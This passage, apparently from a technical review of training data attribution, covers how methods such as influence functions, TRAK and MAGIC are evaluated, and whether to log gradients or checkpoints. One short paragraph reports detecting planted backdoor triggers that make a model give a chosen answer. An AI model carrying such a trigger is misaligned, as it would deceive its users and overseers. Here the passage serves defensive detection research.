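Traceprop and the one-pass version of LogIX are equally accurate. The difference in LDS is 0.002, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.008. Without the curvature correction, Traceprop's LDS drops to between 0.59 and 0.60, so the small tables are worth keeping, even though they account for about two-thirds of the overhead on the smaller Pythia model. Nautival fairly describes Traceprop as a way to get existing scores with fewer resources, not as a better estimator.

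These figures give little idea of how much overhead logging would add to pretraining. They come from short fine-tuning runs with LoRA, using 200 steps of eight examples each for the 1B model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer, so there is much less gradient to compress than in full training. Traceprop's advantage also shrank from a factor of 4.1 to 2.4 on the larger model. The two measurements are hard to compare because they used different number formats, and Nautival looked for the cause of the growth but did not find it.

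### Where the logged gradients did not help

Nautival also reports several failures. When Pythia-160M learned to classify film reviews, the best LDS of any method was about 0.07, too low to tell the methods apart. The model could already do most of what the task required before fine-tuning, so single fine-tuning examples had little effect for an attribution method to find.

To look for label errors, Nautival ranked examples by their influence on their own loss. It scored each ranking by the probability that a mislabelled example ranks above a correctly labelled one, where guessing gives 0.5. Plain gradient products scored 0.795. Gradient length scored the same, because the product of a gradient with itself is its squared length. Correcting for curvature lowered the score slightly, to 0.781. Someone who only wants to clean labels can therefore measure gradient lengths without keeping the store.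 On CIFAR-10 pictures, data value embedding scored 0.67 and influence functions 0.65, while a nearest-neighbour method reached 0.76.

For planted backdoors, where a trigger in the input makes the model give a chosen answer, similarity between hidden states beat every gradient method. Nautival withheld the scores because the experiment failed one of its own checks. The result is still plausible, since an obvious trigger makes the affected examples have similar hidden states.

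### Gradients from the run or from the finished model

Traceprop's appendix compares the two sources of gradients on one GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on 1,000 film reviews. One set of scores summed the gradients saved each time training used an example. The other used gradients computed afterwards from the final weights of the same run, for the same layers. Nautival evaluated both sets of scores against models retrained on 500 subsets.

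| Scoring formula | Saved during training | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.087 ± 0.049 | 0.031 ± 0.067 |
| TRAK | 0.174 ± 0.066 | 0.097 ± 0.051 |

The gradients from the run give a higher LDS with both formulas, but the gaps are about as large as the spread. Nautival concludes only that saving gradients during training doesn't make the scores worse. The two rows also aren't independent evidence, because they use the same model, data and retrained networks.

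The test may also understate the value of a log. The LDS addresses the average-model question, but saved gradients should help most with the single-model question, where data value embedding did well on small digit classifiers. Nobody has yet compared both kinds of gradients from the same language model training run on the single-model question.

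## Checking that the chosen examples explain the prediction

Researchers often show a query next to its top-ranked training examples and let readers judge whether the examples look right. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this an "eye test" and consider it unscientific. There is no known right answer to compare with, and few readers know the dataset well enough to notice better examples that the method missed. The dark dog picture looks like a plausible explanation for the misread cat, but many other dark dogs in the training set might look just as plausible.

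Better checks exist, but some need more access than the method they test. For example, gradient similarity needs only the finished weights and the training data, but checking it by retraining also requires the training procedure. The table lists the checks roughly in order of how much computation they need.

| Check | What it needs | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with random examples and text search | Training data | None |
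| Comparing the examples chosen for different queries | More queries | None |
| Finding deliberately wrong labels | Training procedure | One run |
| Removing the top-ranked examples | Training procedure | Several runs per query |
| LDS with varying seeds | Training procedure | 50 to several hundred runs, or more with several seeds per subset |
| LDS with all randomness fixed | Training procedure, starting weights, seeds and data order | 50 to several hundred runs |
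| Asking people to predict the model's answers | Explanations for many queries, and participants | None |

Someone who has downloaded a trained model can compute influence scores for it but usually can't test them by retraining. They can train a smaller model and test the method on that. This gives some idea of how accurate the method is in general, but not of whether it worked for their query.

### Comparing with random examples and plain similarity

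Randomly chosen examples show how good an explanation can look by luck. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes random training samples among its baselines for this reason, along with BM25 and text-embedding search. For the cat, the random pictures should all be of dogs, because any dog looks somewhat relevant to the answer "dog".

Plain similarity is harder to beat when a query shares words with its source. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) reduces this advantage by corrupting labels consistently to break the overlap in wording. Attribution methods then found the training data behind a fact better than BM25 or hidden-state similarity did. BM25 still had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.68 and 0.83 on three models, where 1 would mean that its first result was always correct. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026)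 finds that redundant and distracting documents in the corpus also make attribution worse.

If text search returns the same documents as an influence method, the influence scores added little for that query. If the lists differ, the comparison can't show which is right. Some evaluation measures favour similarity by definition. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, score explanations by how close the chosen text is to the query in the model's own embeddings. They report that this measure agrees with human judgement better than retraining does, but a nearest-neighbour search in those embeddings would get the best possible score without measuring influence.

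### Checking whether the examples depend on the query

Another quick check is to explain 20 queries, with five examples each, and count how many different training examples appear. The count can range from 5, if every query gets the same examples, to 100, if none repeat. Representer points, Responsibility and influence functions all tend to choose the same examples for different queries.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trace the problem in influence functions to outliers and mislabelled examples that affect the whole model. They therefore judge an example's effect on the query relative to its effect on the model overall. In the same-class test by Hanawa and colleagues, this version succeeded 78 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for ordinary influence functions.

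A method can also be correct when it chooses the same example for many predictions. In the fully fitted one-number model, the 9 is the most influential value for every query above 5. A mislabelled picture may also have affected many of a network's answers, so it is worth running a removal test on a repeated example before discarding it.

### Finding deliberately mislabelled examples

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by checking whether deliberately mislabelled pictures ranked highly by influence on their own loss. To make the errors realistic, they gave each picture the wrong label that a correctly trained model considered most likely.

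This test uses each training example as its own query, so success does not establish that the method correctly explains a prediction for a separate query. For example, the test can't show whether the method connects the right dog picture to the cat.

A method can also easily pass the test without measuring influence. In the one-number model, the gradient product of an example with itself is twice its loss, so the ranking is a list of the worst-fitted examples. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) sensibly includes the loss as a baseline. Nautival found that gradient length did as well as gradient products, and Zhang and colleagues detected flipped labels at better than chance with networks they had not trained. The test is still useful for catching faulty software.

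A planted fact is a more relevant test because it comes with a query. The library from Quirke and colleagues can generate invented facts and score how well a method finds the training items that logically imply an answer. This takes one training run on the invented facts instead of hundreds.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

The most direct test of an explanation is to remove the chosen examples, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes. The test needs a control because removing any data can change a network. For the cat, the owner could train on the full data, on the data without the 50 top-ranked pictures, and on the data without 50 random dog pictures. Using five seeds for each version would take 15 runs.

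In the fully fitted one-number model, removing the top-ranked value, 9, raises the query loss by 12, compared with an average of 1.08 for removing a value at random.

Zhang and colleagues also use a brittleness test, counting how many top-ranked examples they must remove to change the model's answer to a query. A method that needs fewer removals has found a more effective set. If removing 30 pictures changed the answer from "dog" to "cat", those pictures would be a strong explanation, provided that removing 30 random dog pictures didn't have the same effect.

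Removal tests over a whole test set provide much less evidence about single queries. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe a common version in which the tester adds up each example's scores across all queries, removes the examples with the highest totals, and measures the fall in accuracy. A method could do well on this test by finding generally useful examples, even if it explained nearly every query wrongly.

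A failed removal test is hard to interpret because similar pictures left in the training set may cause the network to make the same mistake. Even when the chosen examples are right, the estimate of their effect can be wrong. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) finds that influence functions systematically underestimate the effects of both sets of examples and very influential single examples.

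Ranking whole documents can obscure useful information in influence estimates. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to trace toxic output from a language model with 160 million weights. Removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half cut it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and stray unusual tokens. Targeting 2 per cent of the individual tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

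### Datamodels

With enough retrained models, a researcher can learn the effect of the data directly, without using gradients. A datamodel is a predictor fitted to the results of many training runs. Given a list of which training examples were present, it predicts the retrained model's output on one query. Ilyas and others introduced datamodels in 2022, and Vary and colleagues trace the LDS to this idea.

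The simplest datamodel is linear:

predicted output = constant + sum of wᵢ over all examples i in the subset

The researcher draws random subsets, trains a model on each, records the outputs, and chooses the constant and the weights wᵢ that best fit the outputs. The weights serve as attribution scores. Because a large dataset has many weights to fit, this can take thousands of training runs.

In the fully fitted one-number model, the query losses for the subsets {2, 4}, {2, 9} and {4, 9} are 24.5, 10.125 and 6.125. A datamodel with its constant set to zero fits these losses exactly, with weights of 14.25 for the 2, 10.25 for the 4 and −4.125 for the 9. The negative weight correctly shows that the 9 lowers the loss. But the datamodel predicts a loss of 20.375 for all three values together, when the true loss is 12.5. For the 9 alone it predicts −4.125, which is impossible because this loss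 can't be negative.

A datamodel can perfectly fit the training runs it was built from and still fail on others. Researchers should test it on retrained models that were not used to fit it, ideally ones trained on subsets about as large as those in the question being asked. A datamodel fitted using random halves of the data may not reliably predict the effect of removing five pictures.

### What the LDS misses

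The LDS applies the same kind of additive prediction to scores from any method. It compares only rankings, so it ignores errors in the size of the predicted effects. In the three-step run, TracIn and MAGIC both rank the single removals correctly and have an LDS of 1. But TracIn overstates the effect of skipping the 2 by 43 per cent (41 per cent with exact bookkeeping), while MAGIC is within 1 per cent. Checking the size of an effect also requires comparing the predicted and measured changes.

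Adding up scores also misses joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2, and also on group 3 or 4. For instance, groups 1 and 2 might both teach the same half of a skill, while groups 3 and 4 both teach the other half.

When trained on two groups at a time, the model fails on {1, 2} and {3, 4} and succeeds on the other four pairs. Adding up a fixed score for each group can't predict this. The scores for {1, 2} and {3, 4} have the same combined total as those for {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so the two failing pairs can't both rank below all the successful ones. Leave-one-out retraining can't predict it either, because removing any one group from the full data changes nothing. A nonlinear datamodel can represent the combination, but it doesn't give a simple ranking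 of examples.

Common traits cause a similar problem. Some traits appear in more than half the pictures in the celebrity portrait dataset that *Concept-TRAK* (2025) discusses. Removing a random half of the pictures leaves many examples of such a trait, and the model's behaviour may change sharply only once enough of them are gone. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked pictures show the trait in question. This check requires no retraining, but a similarity search could also pass it.

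It also puts the training time for one minimally useful text-to-image model at about eight days on one graphics processor. Training 64 such models to compute an LDS would take about 512 processor-days.

Vary and colleagues show how to correct for much of the training noise that lowers published scores:

corrected LDS ≈ measured LDS × √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance from training noise divided by the variance from the choice of data. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate λ. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, where λ is 3.43, a measured LDS of 0.3 is corrected to about 0.63 if the tester used one seed per subset, and to about 0.32 if they used twenty. For two fine-tuned language models, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so the correction is much smaller.

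Using few subsets also pulls the score towards zero. With ten subsets, a true LDS of 0.3 would be estimated at about 0.27 on average. When the researchers corrected for this in one experiment, 32 subsets gave as accurate a result as 96 without the correction. These corrections reduce the computation needed to estimate the LDS, but they don't change what it measures.

### One trained model or the training procedure

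Zhang and colleagues object that when seeds vary, the LDS evaluates a training procedure rather than one trained model. TracIn, SGD-influence and data value embedding all trace a single run. If the tester retrains with new seeds, these methods score lower because they capture details of the original run that other runs don't share.

The objection holds even in a small example. Suppose the three-step run uses the values 4, 9 and 4.2, in that order. Skipping the 4 raises the loss by 2.79, and skipping the 4.2 raises it by 2.53. Averaged over all orders, however, skipping the 4.2 raises the loss slightly more than skipping the 4. A method that gave the exact effects for the original run would therefore rank these two values wrongly for the average model, and its LDS would be only 0.5.

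Zhang and colleagues' objection holds for the usual form of the LDS, but a small change to the test resolves it. The tester holds all the randomness fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for MAGIC, by keeping the same starting weights, data order and seeds and leaving a gap wherever a removed example would have appeared. In the example above, the exact effects for the original run would then score 1.

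But without the original seeds and data order, nobody can test an explanation of one particular model this way, however much computing power they have.

One number per example may not be enough, even for the average model. *f-INE* (2025) compares two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while removing the second raises it by 1 per cent, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but removing the first is probably better for someone who plans to retrain once, and removing the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

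### Responsibility and a second network

Khadivpour and colleagues tested Responsibility by checking whether its examples help to predict when a network is wrong. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and collected equal numbers of pictures that it got wrong and pictures that it got right. They then joined each picture to its explanation and trained a second network, the evaluator, to tell the two kinds apart.

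| Explanation given to the evaluator | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.641 | 0.747 |
| Influence functions | 0.612 | Not tested |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.582 | 0.626 |
| None | 0.586 | 0.686 |

The nearest neighbour always came from the class the classifier predicted, so knowing the predicted class can't by itself explain Responsibility's lead on CIFAR-10. This favours the method, but the researchers trained only one evaluator per kind of explanation, and the gaps might have been different if they had repeated the training.

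The result also doesn't show that the chosen pictures caused the predictions. Each chosen picture reveals which weight was most active, and that could help the evaluator even if the picture had never affected the weight. A useful control would be to shuffle the pictures within each class, keep the new assignment fixed, and train the evaluator again. If the evaluator did equally well, its success would not depend on the training history.

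The film-review result is weaker than it looks. The evaluator's precision of 0.762 and recall of 0.974 imply that it predicted the first network would be right on more than nine reviews in ten. The first network was right on 73.3 per cent of reviews, so an evaluator that always answered "right" would have done about as well as the one given Responsibility's examples. The figures for the evaluator without explanations also imply a quite different mix of right and wrong answers, so the two evaluators may not have been given the same test.

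### Responsibility and 300 online workers

Khadivpour and colleagues also recruited 300 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw five pictures with the network's predictions and explanations from two methods. The worker then saw five new pictures with explanations and guessed which of the five classes the network had predicted. Besides the three example-based methods, the study included Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which highlight parts of a picture.

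| Method | Correct guesses (%) | Chosen as more understandable |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 64.8 | 50 |
| Responsibility | 62.6 | 59 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 50 |
| SHAP | 55.4 | 36 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 59 |
| Influence functions | 50.2 | 46 |

The main problem, as the researchers acknowledge, is that all three example-based methods revealed the predicted class. A worker could get every answer right by simply naming the animal or vehicle in the training picture. Nearest neighbour did best even though it uses nothing the network learned apart from its prediction. High accuracy on this task is therefore little evidence that workers understood the network.

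The network had misclassified half of each worker's ten pictures. A worker who ignored the explanations and named what was in the photograph would be right about half the time, so influence functions seem to have added nothing. Khadivpour and colleagues argue that influence functions should have done well if the class were the main factor. But the examples from influence functions may have looked so unlike the query that workers didn't trust them, in which case the difference would be due to appearance.

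Each worker also saw two explanations at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. The researchers tried to get around this by counting, for each method, only the workers who preferred it. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent among those who preferred Responsibility and 81.5 per cent among those who preferred nearest neighbour. However, workers who noticed that an example revealed the answer would prefer the method that supplied it.

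The counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives 75 viewers per method, but showing six methods in pairs to 300 workers means 100 viewers each. The larger number must be right, because each worker chose the more understandable of two methods, so the average method should win half of its comparisons, and the 300 choices average 50 per method. Responsibility was chosen 59 times, which is a modest lead at 59 per cent of 100 viewers, rather than the 79 per cent that 75 viewers would imply.

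Nearest neighbour gave the lowest accuracy in the test with the second network and the highest in the test with people. Khadivpour and colleagues concede that this complicates their results but still suggest, on poor evidence, that the evaluator approximates human users.

### Better tests with people

Other user studies avoid giving away the answer, although they test highlighted words or pixels, not training examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) showed participants explanations only while they were learning how a model behaved. In the test phase, participants had to predict the model's answers on new reviews and edit reviews to make the model less confident. For a BERT classifier, participants who had seen popular kinds of highlighting did no better at the editing task than those who had seen no explanation.

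*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 people with the same separation between learning and testing. One group saw no explanations, and another saw uninformative highlighting, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention. The group with uninformative highlighting did worse than the group with no explanations. A study of training examples could use random examples from the predicted class for the same purpose.

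In *CoAX* (2026), each of 335 participants saw either one type of explanation or none, so the researchers could tell which type had affected the answers. Before the experiment, they excluded another 165 people (a third of applicants) who failed a comprehension check, so the results may not hold for less attentive users.

For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners from their own networks and surveyed 31 model developers about what they want from training examples. Developers generally preferred explanations that point to groups of training data over single examples, and wanted the results to be stable. The sample is small, and the researchers did not measure whether either kind of explanation improves understanding, but the findings suggest that a developer would find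 a group such as "dark photographs of dogs" more useful than a single dark photograph of a dog. Poché and colleagues add that influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones, and call for user studies on whether people benefit from them.

### Choosing a few examples to show

Even with a perfect ranking, five or ten examples must still be chosen for a person to read. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose three simple measures: how well the model's outputs on the examples match the prediction, how much the examples differ from one another, and how many there are. In a test with rotated digits, the selection method whose examples matched best also gave the least varied set. The measures can narrow the options for a user study, but they don't test influence.

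Schoenegger and Roth calculate their gradient-based measure of a selection as follows:

selection relevance = (squared length of the query's gradient) / (squared error of the reconstruction)

The query's gradient is reconstructed as a weighted sum of the selected examples' gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The result is reported in decibels, where 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than a gradient of zero.

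Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models and explained 1,000 outputs with sets of 1 to 25 training examples. With ten examples from a gradient-based ranking, choosing the most influential gave about −22 decibels, choosing at random gave −2.6, and choosing the least influential gave −0.1, the best result among the gradient-based selections. They suggest that this result is reasonable because removing the least influential examples is unlikely to change the model's answer.

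The rule about weights suggests a less favorable explanation. In the fully fitted one-number model, the query's gradient is −5. The 9 alone has a gradient of −4 and scores 14 decibels. An example with a gradient of −40 would push the model in the same direction but score −17 decibels, because the rule doesn't allow a smaller weight. An example with a gradient of zero, which wouldn't change the model, would score 0. The measure may therefore penalize the most influential examples for having large gradients, even when they are relevant.

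In the supporting experiment, the correlation between relevance and the gain from briefly training on the selected examples was only 0.09 over all selections. It rose to 0.58 for selections above 0 decibels, but the gradient-based selections of ten examples averaged below 0 decibels. The experiment therefore supports the measure mainly for examples selected by text search.

Schoenegger and Roth's own selection method takes the 100 top-ranked examples and adds them one at a time, favouring examples that represent many of the others. Each candidate gets the score

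(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

where a more influential example has a lower cost. With λ = 0 the method simply picks the top of the ranking, and with λ = 1 it considers only coverage. For ten examples found by text search, the score rose from 22 decibels at λ = 0 to 30 at λ = 0.5, then fell to 15.5 at λ = 1. Gradient-based selections improved by a few decibels but remained worse than random ones.

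Coverage removes near-copies, which leaves room for examples that add new information. But if the top of the cat's ranking contained 40 versions of the same dark dog, the repetition itself might have caused the mistake. An explanation that shows only one of them should also give the number of copies.

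## Deciding whether training records are worth their cost

A developer has to decide what to save from a training run before anyone has asked for an explanation. Saving everything is expensive, and for some questions the records add little.

### How much accuracy the records add

Quirke and colleagues compared methods that use training records with methods that need only the final weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, scored the training data for 50 queries, and checked the scores against 400 retrained models. The last column uses the same normal approximation as before to convert each LDS into how many times out of 100 the method would correctly pick which of two subsets gives the higher loss.

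| Method | Records needed | LDS | Correct picks in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Everything needed for an exact replay | 0.983 | 94 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | 63 |
| EK-FAC | None | 0.257 | 59 |
| TrackStar | None | 0.184 | 56 |

Guessing would give 50, so checkpoints bring a small gain and an exact replay brings a very large one.

These figures almost certainly concern the single-model question. Bergson drops an example by multiplying its loss by zero, which leaves the data order and batches unchanged, so it can retrain with the same seed. Quirke and colleagues don't say explicitly that all 400 models shared a seed, but MAGIC's score is hard to explain otherwise. If each model had a different seed, and training noise were as large as Vary and colleagues measured in two other fine-tuned language models, even a perfect predictor of the average would score at most about 0.92.

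The advantage of checkpoints is less certain for the average-model question. EleutherAI, the research group behind Bergson, published *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* with a test against models retrained with five different seeds. On 481 queries, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.476 and EK-FAC 0.468, each with a margin of 0.015. SOURCE's lead was therefore only 0.008, compared with 0.13 in the other experiment. The change of question may not be the only reason for the smaller lead, because this test removed half of the data at a time and the learning rate was about 27 times lower.

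EleutherAI's test doesn't include MAGIC, but the noise estimates give a rough idea of how well it would do. If MAGIC predicted one run perfectly, its predictions for the two fine-tuned language models should still have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the average model. For the much noisier CIFAR-10 classifier, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.48. A replay would therefore probably help someone who fine-tunes a language model and wants to predict the effect of removing a small part of the data, whether they ask about one run or the average model. For an image classifier trained from scratch, a replay could help much less with predicting the average model.

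A single replay also can't show how typical its scores are. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models, ran MAGIC with several data orders, and each run's validation gave a rank correlation of 1.00. But pilot work had suggested that scores from one seed can contain noise that this validation misses, so the study trusted a document's rank only if it recurred across many of the seeds. *f-INE* points out that deleting data because it had little influence in one run can lower performance in the next. Answering the average-model question well therefore takes records from several runs. Such records also let Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how removing data changes the spread of retrained models' outputs.

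### Results on larger models

*dattri-LLM*, published in September 2026, reports accuracy tests on models up to OLMo-3-7B and speed tests on models with up to 110 billion weights. For the accuracy tests, the researchers trained each model further on 512 short Wikipedia passages. To test the single-model question directly, they then left out 50 of the passages one at a time, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and measured the change in loss on 64 queries.

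The comparison includes AdamW-influence, a method from *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). Like data value embedding, it works backward through gradients saved during training, but it also accounts for the running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps. Its compressed version uses a random subset of each layer's gradient entries. The table gives the rank correlation with the measured effects and, in brackets, the seconds needed to score all 64 queries on one graphics processor.

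| Method | Records needed | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Everything needed for an exact replay | 0.833 (1,265) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, full | Gradients and optimizer state from every step | 0.845 (1,137) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, compressed | A selection of the same | 0.762 (28) | 0.639 (103) | 0.633 (170) |
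| SOURCE | Checkpoints | 0.773 (846) | 0.275 (28,026) | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | None | 0.664 (17) | 0.434 (447) | 0.402 (3,444) |
| TrackStar | None | 0.523 (34) | 0.332 (289) | 0.374 (368) |

On OLMo, compressed AdamW-influence is clearly more accurate than EK-FAC and takes a twentieth of the time. The times exclude training, so they leave out any slowdown from saving the gradients. SOURCE beats EK-FAC on GPT-2, but on Qwen it takes almost eight hours and does much worse than EK-FAC, so using more records doesn't guarantee a better score.

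Each of these runs lasted only 16 steps and used a low learning rate. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, the learning rate and the length of the run determine much of the error in methods of this kind. AdamW-influence may be less accurate over thousands of steps.

The memory failures occurred because the runs exceeded the 183 gigabytes on one processor, and training fewer weights avoids them. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights by training only small LoRA matrices, on 130 million tokens of mostly hazard-related text. When they removed the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful for answering biosecurity questions and retrained the model, the loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens.

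### Better scores or a saved pass

Replaying training recovers how each step's effect carried through the later steps, which nobody can compute from the final weights. A log of gradients can provide this too, but only if the scoring uses the order of the training steps, as AdamW-influence and data value embedding do.

Traceprop uses its logged gradients much like gradients computed from the finished model. The main benefit of the log is therefore avoiding a later pass through the training data, and Nautiyal found no clear gain in accuracy from using it. AdamW-influence and EK-FAC differ in both their formulas and the source of their gradients, so the OLMo results don't contradict this finding.

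Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to an exact replay that time and hardware allow. They recommend a replay especially when the precise order of the top examples matters, as when an explanation shows only five. For many queries, they suggest a gradient store. This is good advice for the single-model question, though the Qwen result is a reason to test SOURCE before relying on it. For the average-model question, EleutherAI's own figures give little reason to save checkpoints.

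The next three calculations are illustrations. They combine measurements from different models and software, so a developer should repeat them with their own figures.

### How many queries there will be

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the timings from Ilyas and Engstrom work out as follows.

| Queries | MAGIC | TRAK or EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 5 to 25 hours |
| 20 | 5 hours | 5 to 25 hours |
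| 100 | 25 hours | 5 to 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 250 hours | 5 to 25 hours |

With newer software, EK-FAC can become faster than MAGIC well before 20 queries. In the *dattri-LLM* test on GPT-2, MAGIC took about 20 seconds per query, while different versions of EK-FAC took between 15 and 171 seconds for all 64 queries. If EK-FAC's time stays the same for fewer queries, it becomes faster than MAGIC at one to nine queries, depending on the version.

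How well that assumption holds depends on the software. On a model with 410 million weights, dattri-LLM's version of EK-FAC took 223 seconds for one query and 230 seconds for 16, while Bergson's took 278 seconds for one and 461 seconds for 16.

MAGIC was more accurate on GPT-2, so the choice depends on accuracy as well as speed. Waiting 20 seconds or even 15 minutes for a better answer is reasonable when one decision is disputed, but few people would wait ten days for answers to a thousand routine queries.

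A service that has to explain every output needs an even faster method. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the rankings of a slower influence method for image generators. The network answers a query in milliseconds, uses 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation than the slower method, and keeps most of that method's accuracy. It learns from the finished generator and the training images, so it needs no records from training.

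*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) instead proposes storing, for each training example, how much every weight would change if that example counted slightly more or less. A query then takes two ordinary runs of the model per stored example, with no gradients. On a small digit classifier, the LDS was 0.49, but the correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only about 0.02. The record for each example is also as large as the model, which means 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion 32-bit weights. The method might suit a few large sources, such as a publisher's whole archive, but not millions of separate documents.

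### How likely anyone is to ask

Logging slows down every training run, while a later pass through the data is necessary only if someone asks for an explanation. Logging pays if

chance of being asked > (slowdown × number of epochs) / (number of later passes)

Here the slowdown from logging is measured as a fraction of training time, and a later pass takes as long as one epoch. The table shows the lowest chance of needing the records at which logging is worth the slowdown, if one later pass would be enough without them.

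| Logging software | Slowdown | One-epoch run | Ten-epoch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceprop on Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Traceprop on Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 11.3% | Never pays |
| Bergson's gradient logging | 17% | 17% | Never pays |

In a ten-epoch run, an 11.3 per cent slowdown adds 1.13 epochs, which is more than the later pass that logging would save. If the later work needs two passes, one for gradients and one for curvature, all the thresholds halve, and logging could be worthwhile even in the ten-epoch run. But if a text search first narrows the data to 1 per cent, the later pass takes a hundredth of an epoch, and none of these logs would be worthwhile.

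A team that trains ten trial models and releases one has to log all ten to be sure of having the released model's log, unless it can repeat that model's run exactly with logging switched on. Logging all ten multiplies the thresholds by ten.

The calculation is different for the single-model question, because a later pass over the final weights can't replace missing training records. The alternative is to repeat the whole run, which may not be possible. Keeping records that slow training by 2.6 per cent is therefore worthwhile if the chance that someone will ask the question is above 2.6 per cent, regardless of the number of epochs.

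### How much there is to store

The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A checkpoint for an exact restart also needs Adam's two running averages. Storing the weights and both averages at 32 bits takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 gigabytes. The smallest store Nautiyal measured takes 2 kilobytes per training example.

| Records | Size |
|---|---|
| Ten checkpoints, weights only | 140 GB |
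| Ten checkpoints with Adam's state | 840 GB |
| Gradients for 1 million examples | 2 GB |
| Gradients for 70 million examples | 140 GB |
| Gradients for 3.2 billion documents, as in OLMo's training data | 6.4 TB |

Gradients usually take much less space than checkpoints for fine-tuning, but much more for pretraining. The 2-kilobyte store covers only the last block of the network and doesn't correct for curvature. At the roughly 9 kilobytes per example in Traceprop's main experiment, gradients for 16 million examples take as much space as the ten smaller checkpoints. Saving a new gradient each time training uses an example multiplies the total by the number of epochs.

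Saving checkpoints postpones most of the work, because someone still has to compute a gradient for every training example at each checkpoint. MAGIC lets the developer trade storage for time more directly. Bergson offers a version of MAGIC in which the number of stored states is roughly the square root of the number of training steps, so it repeats less of the training than the original scheme. A run of 10,000 steps requires about 100 states, or 8.4 terabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model.

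### Costs outside the computing bill

An exact replay requires special training software. According to the *Training* page of the Bergson library's documentation, its developers know of no standard training software that supports the kind of differentiation MAGIC needs, and they have not tested their own beyond 7 billion parameters. Bergson's versions of MAGIC and SOURCE also run the training themselves, so the dattri-LLM researchers could not use them with OLMo's training software. Gradient logging is easier to add because dattri-LLM can wrap around an existing training program without changing its code.

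Making training deterministic tends to slow it down. For its exact reruns, dattri-LLM used full 32-bit arithmetic, switched off a faster but less precise number format, and chose deterministic versions of the processor's operations. It also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and removing dropout can change the resulting model.

Stored records also raise privacy questions. A gradient depends on the example it came from, so a developer can't assume that compressing it makes it anonymous. If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may have to delete the matching gradients too. dattri-LLM's store makes them easy to find because it files each gradient under a code computed from the example's content. Deleting the example itself can make an exact replay impossible, because a replay needs every original batch. Old checkpoints still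 reflect what the model learned from the deleted data. Nautiyal's software can reduce that data's influence on a model, but Nautiyal recommends certified methods to anyone with a strict duty to erase data.

Traceprop can also export a report for Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which requires those who use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs. These logs cover the system in operation, so Article 26 is a weak reason to keep gradients from training.

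### The least worth keeping

A developer who doesn't expect to need explanations can still keep the option open for little money by saving:

- the random seeds, and the random-number generator's state at each checkpoint;
- the data order, with the exact version of the data after filtering;
- the full training configuration, including default values and the learning rate at each step;
- the software versions, and the type and number of processors;
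- the starting weights and a few full checkpoints with the optimizer's state, including one at the end of each training stage.

Training records other than the data and the weights take little storage. At four bytes per entry, recording the order in which 10 million examples were used takes 40 megabytes per epoch, less than a thousandth of the size of a full checkpoint.

EleutherAI's GPT-2 model is a good example of a model with training records. It comes with the seed, the configuration, the learning rate and loss at every step, and full checkpoints from the start of training and every 291 steps after that. The seven checkpoints take about 10 gigabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter. EleutherAI's *GPT 2 wikitext chunks* has a smaller record, with a finished model and a complete configuration file for the run that produced it.

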